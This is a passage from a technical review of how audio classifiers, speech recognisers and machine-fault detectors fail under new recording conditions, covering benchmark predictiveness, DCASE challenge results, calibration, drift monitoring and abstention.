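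According to the survey, the main drawback of these methods is memory use, because most of them have to calculate how every adjustment would affect the output. E-BATS, a newer method, leaves the recogniser unchanged and adjusts only a short list of additional inputs. In *Test-time adaptation for speech enhancement with an autoregressive speech prior*, Kammoun, Leglaive and colleagues (2026) instead adjust a speech enhancer until its output resembles clean speech. Sound quality improved, mostly with noise unlike that in training, but the experiments with MetricGAN+ and SAM-Audio give little reason to expect that this would reduce word errors.

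### How much of the gap closes, and what that suggests about causes

To make the gains easier to compare, the table divides each gain under the new condition by the initial performance gap between the familiar and new conditions. For *Mega-ASR*, the familiar condition is clean LibriSpeech.

| Repair | Task | Original gap | Share recovered | Effect in the familiar condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
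| Spectrum correction | Scenes, two phones | 11.4 points | 74% | 1.5 points better |
| Impulse responses and Freq-MixStyle, CP-ResNet | Scenes, new simulated devices | 22.5 points | 49% | 1.5 points worse |
| Impulse responses and Freq-MixStyle, PaSST | Scenes, new simulated devices | 15.8 points | 21% | 1.5 points worse |
| Fine-tuning per device, baseline | Scenes, known devices except A | 11.6 points | 16% | 1.2 points better |
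| *Mega-ASR* training | Speech, VOiCES | 7.3 points | 22% | 0.2 points worse |
| SMOTE | Machines, target domain | 12.2 points | 26% | 1.1 points worse |
| Local density, dividing | Machines, target domain | 12.2 points | 66% | 4.0 points worse |

The share of each gap that a repair recovers is only a rough guide to how well it works, because part of the gap may come from poorer recordings, which none of these repairs can restore. Networks already trained on varied sound also have less to gain.

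Few repairs work unchanged in all three tasks. Subtracting a clip's average spectrum suits speech better than scenes, and in machine monitoring it could remove a steady hum that signals a fault. Freq-MixStyle has spread further than most repairs. *DG-SED* (2024) adopts it for detecting individual sound events, such as a barking dog, reasoning that differences between datasets also show up mainly in the frequency bands. Researchers train on simulated conditions in all three tasks, and the results are most convincing where they checked the simulation against real recordings.

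Training on more varied sound helped in each task, which supports uneven coverage as a shared cause. But a repair can help for reasons its designers didn't intend. Mixup, which doesn't target differences between microphones, raised CP-ResNet's accuracy on new devices by 2.4 points, about half the gain from impulse responses. Some of the gain from impulse responses may therefore come from a general reduction in overfitting. Freq-MixStyle's gain of 9.7 points is much harder to explain this way.

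It is similarly unclear how much of the improvement from local-density correction on later data comes from handling the mismatch between domains. The correction also brought substantial gains for frozen encoders on the 2020 machine data, where training and test conditions match, and healthy sounds can form tight and loose clusters even within a single domain.

A failed repair is even weaker evidence about what caused the errors. Enhancement raised Whisper's error rate on noisy consultations, but noise was still part of the problem, since Whisper made more errors as the noise grew stronger. The enhancer removed some of the noise but introduced distortions that harmed recognition more than the removed noise had.

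## Can the failure be foreseen before deployment or noticed afterwards?

A test before deployment can predict a failure only if it includes the change that causes the failure. Public speech benchmarks predict fairly well which recogniser will do better on other recordings, but they predict poorly how many words it will get wrong. For machine sounds, development scores barely distinguish between the better detectors. After deployment, software can often detect that the sound has changed, but without labelled recordings it is hard to tell whether the outputs have got worse.

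### Speech benchmarks and real use

In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook (2020) tested how well public benchmarks predict results on a company's own recordings. They trained seven models of the same design on public English speech: one on each of five collections, one on all five together, and one on all five with added noise and echo. They ran the models on the public test sets and on social media videos that none had trained on.

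The table gives word error rates without a separate language model. The last column averages three sets of videos, from clean to very noisy.

| Training data | Average, public test sets | TED talks | Common Voice | Company's videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles read aloud | 50.4% | 42.1% | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Common Voice | 31.2% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 69.8% |
| Telephone conversations | 20.6% | 12.4% | 50.7% | 35.8% |
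| TED talks | 20.0% | 7.9% | 36.7% | 33.4% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 17.4% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 38.8% |
| All five | 6.6% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 23.8% |
| All five, with noise and echo | 6.8% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 23.3% |

Likhomanenko and colleagues conclude that the average over enough benchmarks is a good proxy for performance on real-world recordings. Its correlation with the video results in the table is 0.93, though the two worst models account for much of that.

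Individual test sets differ widely in how well they predict results on the videos. The researchers calculated that results on TED talks account for 90% of the variation in the video results, while results on Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, account for only 20%. One reason is that the model trained on Common Voice gets 15.4% of the words wrong on that collection's own test set but 69.8% on the videos.

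Even the average WER on the public tests predicts only how the models rank on the videos, not how high their error rates will be. The model trained on all five collections had an average WER of 6.6% on the public tests and 23.8% on the videos. The finding also comes from only seven models of one design, so it may not hold generally, though *ASR in German* (2022) found similar problems with six German models on thirteen datasets.

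Transcribed recordings from the intended use would give a better estimate of the error rate, and a developer could also use some of them for training. After fine-tuning on one hour of videos, the model trained on all five collections was about as accurate as one trained on 5,000 hours of videos.

Customer calls are harder for speech recognisers than most benchmarks. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) ran three commercial recognisers on 50 call-centre conversations (2.2 hours of speech). For comparison, they used two older collections of phone calls, Switchboard (strangers talking about set topics) and CallHome (friends and relatives).

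| Recogniser | Customer calls | CallHome | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17.9% | 17.7% | 11.6% |
| Second | 19.2% | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| Third | 16.5% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| Best published research system | not tested | 9% | 5% |

Each recogniser's WER on CallHome is within one point of its WER on customer calls, so a suitable benchmark, run on the same recogniser in the same way, would have predicted average WER on those calls well. Szymański and colleagues present their results as evidence that benchmarks overstate accuracy, but most of the gap is between the published figures and the commercial systems' results on the same benchmark recordings.

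The researchers give two reasons for that gap. First, research systems usually received audio already cut into utterances, whereas the commercial ones had to find the speech in five-minute recordings. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) also warns that using pre-cut audio can make the WER artificially low. Second, research systems often used a language model fitted to the benchmark's own training text.

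Another weakness of Switchboard is that 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, according to *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Newer models may also improve their benchmark scores without recognising speech any better in general. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) argues that a flexible model can learn the transcription conventions of several benchmarks and use acoustic cues to switch between them.

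WER on customer calls also varies between industries, which the average does not show. The third recogniser's WER was 13.7% for one kind of insurance call and 21.0% for travel bookings, which contain more dates, places and names. For legal reasons, Szymański and colleagues could not name the recognisers or release the calls, so others cannot repeat the test with current systems. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) applies the same approach to Arabic, using real-world phone calls to compare research models and commercial services.

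Shah and colleagues point out that field recordings may give an accurate average error rate but don't show which kind of distortion a model handles badly, because nobody controlled the noise. A developer therefore needs field recordings to estimate the error rate and controlled changes to the audio to find the causes of the errors.

The score should also reflect what the transcript is for. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary voicemail systems. One has a WER of 3% but gets every phone number wrong. The other has a WER of 3.5% but gets almost all the numbers right, and most users would prefer it.

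### Simulated rooms and synthetic voices

Simulation predicts the effect of a room far better than the effect of a speaker's voice. In the office that Saini and colleagues measured, simulated echo gave an average WER within 1.3 points of the WER with real echo. But when Tay and colleagues replaced real children's speech with synthetic voices speaking the same words, the WER of Whisper Large V3 fell from 21.7% to 3.7%. That is lower than its 4.2% on ordinary read English, so a developer who relied on the synthetic voices would have expected no difficulty with children.

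The synthetic voices, made with the speech generator Qwen3-TTS, reproduced broad features of a child's speech such as pitch, but not the hesitations. Engineers can calculate a room's effect on sound from an equation whose terms they can measure, but nobody has a comparable equation for how a four-year-old talks.

Mixing real speech with recorded noise is a less extreme case, but Aksënova and colleagues note that it ignores the Lombard effect, the tendency of people in noisy places to speak louder and change how they pronounce words. This could make the mixtures either harder or easier to recognise than real noisy speech, because louder speech stands out better from the noise but may sound less like the speech in the training data.

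A test must also use the settings the software will have in deployment. Some recognisers built on language models take a written instruction along with the audio. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded instructions to transcribe the speech and output nothing else. In English, the standard deviation of the error rate across the ten wordings was at most 0.6 points. In Chinese, it was 8.3 points for older speakers, 13.7 for regional accents and 46.1 for children. A developer who changes the instruction after testing may therefore get very different error rates on the same recordings.

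### Development scores and hidden tests

DCASE entrants can test their systems on a labelled development set before the organisers score them on hidden labels, so the competition also tests how well developers can predict their own results. In the 2025 acoustic scene task, development accuracy was a good guide to hidden-test accuracy. Of the 32 listed systems, including the baseline, 28 had a hidden-test accuracy within 3.6 percentage points of their development accuracy.

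This agreement in overall accuracy does not extend to new devices. Zhou's system and one of Zhang's both scored 58.5% in development, but on unfamiliar devices in the hidden test they scored 46.6% and 55.0% respectively. The public test data include three devices absent from the training data, but all three are simulated, and results on familiar devices make up most of the average.

The other four systems, all from Han's team, lost 20 to 29 points of accuracy. The first fell from 55.0% to 26.4%. The cause has not been established, but accuracy was almost as low on familiar devices as on new ones. If the fault arose when the team prepared its submission, running the final version on 50 labelled clips would probably have revealed it, since chance typically moves an accuracy of 55% by only about seven points with that many clips.

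Predictions for machine sounds are much less reliable. For the 2026 task, DCASE published AUC values on both sets of machines. The table averages them for selected systems:

| System | AUC, development machines | AUC, final machines | Official rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krag (AAU) | 76.2% | 65.8% | 19 |
| Kwon (KIST) | 75.0% | 59.5% | 110 |
| Huang (WHU) | 74.6% | 68.6% | 4 |
| Fujimura (MERL) | 73.1% | 74.0% | 1 |
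| SNU | 69.4% | 50.1% | 169 |
| Autoencoder baseline | 60.1% | 62.4% | 68 |

Kwon's system had the second-highest development AUC among the 52 teams' best entries, yet it did worse than the simple baseline on the final machines. The SNU system's performance fell to chance level.

Across all 52 teams and the baseline, the correlation between average development AUC and official score is about 0.58. Among the 19 teams with a development AUC above 70%, it is only about 0.2. Narrowing the range tends to lower a correlation, but a buyer choosing between good detectors faces that same narrow range. Development results can therefore help a buyer rule out poor detectors, but they are little help in finding the best one.

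The 2026 results continue an earlier pattern. Nishida and colleagues reported after the 2025 challenge that a high development AUC did not indicate a high AUC on the final machines, and said this had been typical since 2023, when the final test first used new types of machine. Developers can tune their systems on recordings of faults in seven machines, but choices that suit those faults may not suit new machines such as a sander or a toothbrush. The scene task keeps the same ten scenes and most of the same devices, so its development set resembles its final test much more closely.

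Even a good score on the final machines doesn't predict results in a factory, because Nishida and colleagues recorded them in a laboratory. A field trial would have to run through months of normal production, including changes in speed and neighbouring machinery. The installer would count false alarms per week and check later repairs for faults that the detector missed.

### Choosing a detector without recordings of faults

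Mkrtchian tested whether recordings of healthy machines could predict performance better than the development score does. The reasoning is that a detector with a single threshold works best if healthy clips from the source and target domains get similar scores. The method has four steps for each candidate detector:

1. Set aside a random half of the healthy training clips from each domain, and build the detector from the rest.
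2. Score the clips that were set aside.
3. For every possible threshold, compare the share of source clips below it with the share of target clips below it. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance.
4. Repeat this with ten random splits and average the distances.

If 90% of healthy source clips but only 30% of healthy target clips score below some threshold, the KS distance is at least 0.6. A small distance means one threshold would give both domains similar false-alarm rates.

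Mkrtchian calculated the distances on the 2025 development machines for 45 versions of a detector, all with the same frozen encoder, and compared them with the official scores on the final machines. The rank correlation with the official scores, which measures how well two orderings agree, was 0.91 for the distances and 0.06 for the development scores. The version with the best development score reached 55.8% on the final machines, while the one with the smallest distance reached 59.3%.

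The method worked less well on earlier data. With a slightly larger set of 51 versions, the correlation was 0.54 in 2023 and −0.10 in 2024, compared with 0.81 in 2025. Many versions are close variants of each other, and after Mkrtchian accounted for this, only the 2025 result was clearly better than chance.

A fixed rule of always converting the two domains' scores to a common scale worked about as well as choosing a version by distance. The fixed rule gave 63.7% on the 2023 data and 57.7% on the 2024 data, against 63.5% and 56.3% for the versions chosen by distance. An installer with no other information would do better to follow the fixed rule.

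The distance also doesn't measure whether a detector recognises faults. A useless detector may treat healthy clips from both domains alike, and the method chose such a version in three of five trials. Mkrtchian added a rule that first removes the 10% of detector versions with the lowest development scores. This prevented the worst choices but requires labelled faults from other machines.

Small samples add uncertainty. Ten target clips leave only five in each split, and the distance then averages about 0.36 even if the two domains have identical scores. The eight final machines of 2025 are also a small sample. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) counts 174 separate machine tasks in the challenges from 2022 to 2025, so a much broader test is possible.

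### When a confident answer is wrong

After deployment, the easiest warning sign to obtain is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer. A classifier is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Users can then ignore or check the uncertain answers.

Log loss penalises a classifier for giving the correct answer a low probability:

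log loss = −average of ln p(correct scene)

Giving the correct scene a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the log loss total before averaging, and giving it 0.1% adds 6.9. A classifier that always gives each of the ten scenes a probability of 10% has a log loss of ln 10, or 2.30.

In the 2025 scene task, one of Chang's systems had an accuracy of 59.0%, far above chance, but its log loss of 3.10 was worse than that of uniform guesses. Even if the system was as unsure as possible about the clips it got right, it typically gave the correct scene a probability below 1.5% on the clips it got wrong, so its errors were mostly confident. The winner had only slightly higher accuracy (61.5%) but a log loss of 1.10.

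Accuracy and calibration can differ even more. One of Han's systems got only 32.6% of the clips right but had a log loss of 1.88, much better than Chang's. The organisers ranked systems by accuracy, so teams had little reason to improve their probabilities.

The standard remedy, temperature scaling, makes a classifier less confident without changing its answers, so its accuracy stays the same. It raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two possible answers at 99% and 1%, a temperature T of 3 gives 82% and 18%. But the developer chooses T using labelled recordings, and the value that suits those recordings may be too low if the classifier makes more errors with a new microphone.

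Speech recognisers can give a high probability to text that nobody spoke, as Barański and colleagues found with Whisper. A rule that accepts every high-probability transcript would therefore accept some invented text.

### Estimating errors without labels

If a classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy that requires no labelled clips. If its average confidence on a thousand new clips is 62%, it should classify about 620 of them correctly. Users most need this estimate when conditions change, but new conditions can make the classifier overconfident, and the estimate is then too high.

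Such estimates can be far off for machine-sound detectors. Mkrtchian set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but they produced about 21%. Converting the two domains' scores to a common scale brought their false-alarm rates closer on average, but it widened the gap on the seven development machines, mainly because of the toy car.

The number of healthy clips also limits how low a false-alarm rate an installer can set from the data. Ten clips from the target domain can support a threshold for a rate of about one in eleven, but not one in a hundred. A threshold for a lower rate depends on assumptions about scores higher than any of the ten. Zhang and Li identified unstable extreme scores as a main cause of failure in their 2026 experiments. Their system's performance still fell from 61.4% in development to 55.2% in the final test.

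Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in transcripts by looking for disagreement between two runs of the same recogniser. Aparin and colleagues predicted invented text from the model's internal activity. Atwany and colleagues used internal activity to measure how much a collection of recordings differs from audiobooks, and found more invented text in collections that differed more.

A developer could measure that distance before relying on a recogniser in the new collection, because the measurement requires no transcripts from it. But the distance describes a whole collection and doesn't give an error rate for one user in one room.

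Labelling a small random sample is slower but more dependable. If a scene classifier gets 60% of 200 randomly chosen clips right, its true accuracy is probably within seven percentage points of that. The sample has to come from the new conditions and cover varied places and times. Machine faults are harder to label because an installer may not know whether a clip was normal until someone next opens the machine.

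### Noticing that conditions have changed

A drift monitor compares recent recordings, embeddings or scores with those from before deployment. A new microphone should change the average spectrum. A short visit to a park could also change it, so the monitor would have to average over hours or days to avoid confusing the two.

A change in the sound does not always reduce the model's accuracy. When Masoudian and colleagues removed most of the device information from a scene classifier's embeddings, accuracy on unfamiliar devices hardly rose. A monitor based on embeddings that contain this information might flag every new phone, whether or not the classifier was less accurate on its recordings.

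More data makes a monitor more sensitive to harmless changes. Suppose it uses the KS distance to compare two sets of n scores. By the usual formula, chance alone exceeds the following value in only 5% of cases:

1.36 × √(2/n)

With 100 scores in each set, this is 0.19. With 8,640, the number of ten-second clips in a day, it is 0.02, a difference too small to matter to most users. The formula also assumes that clips are independent, but consecutive clips from one machine are not. An installer should therefore set the alarm to trigger at the size of change that lowered performance in earlier tests.

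Machine monitoring is also harder because faults themselves change the sound. If anomaly scores rise, the machine may be failing or only running faster. The machine's controller may record its speed, which can help distinguish these cases, and a second microphone farther away may pick up a new source of noise. If the scores of every machine in the hall rise in the same minute, new noise is more likely than simultaneous faults. Falling scores deserve attention too, because they can make the detector miss faults without any visible sign.

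In speech recognition, counting words can reveal the worst failures. A monitor that flags transcripts far from roughly two words per second of speech would catch the nearly empty transcripts that Deepgram Nova-3 produced when several people talked in the background, and the long invented passages that Tay and colleagues observed in Japanese and Korean conversations. It would miss a single wrong word, such as "can't" in place of "can", which may matter more to the user.

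### Withholding an answer

A system that detects difficult conditions can abstain, for instance by asking the user to repeat a sentence. Suppose a voice assistant receives 1,000 requests, 800 in quiet rooms and 200 in noisy ones, and fails on 5% of the quiet requests and 50% of the noisy ones, or 140 in total. If it abstains on all the noisy requests, it fails on 40 of the 800 it answers, so the failure rate drops from 14% to 5%. But it also abstains on 100 requests it would have handled correctly.

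Tay and colleagues propose abstaining beyond a certain amount of echo, but they do not test how well this works. An assistant would also need to estimate the echo from the user's speech alone, and its echo limit might not hold when there is also noise. Signal-to-noise ratio is easier to estimate, but the review of the URGENT 2024 competition found that it is often a misleading measure of difficulty.

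Such a gate is itself an audio classifier and can fail under the same new conditions as the model it protects. In speech recognition, the small classifier in *Mega-ASR* separated clean from degraded recordings well enough to keep accuracy high on both. But when the microphone was distant, Whisper made almost three times as many errors behind the voice activity detector that Mansoor and colleagues tested.

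When a detector in a factory abstains, the machine goes unmonitored. A detector that raised no alarms at speeds outside the range in its training data would avoid many false alarms but miss every fault at those speeds. It may also be unreliable within the range, as the slide rail results in the tests by Dohi and colleagues suggest. An installer should therefore also test the detector at speeds between those in the training data before relying on a speed limit.
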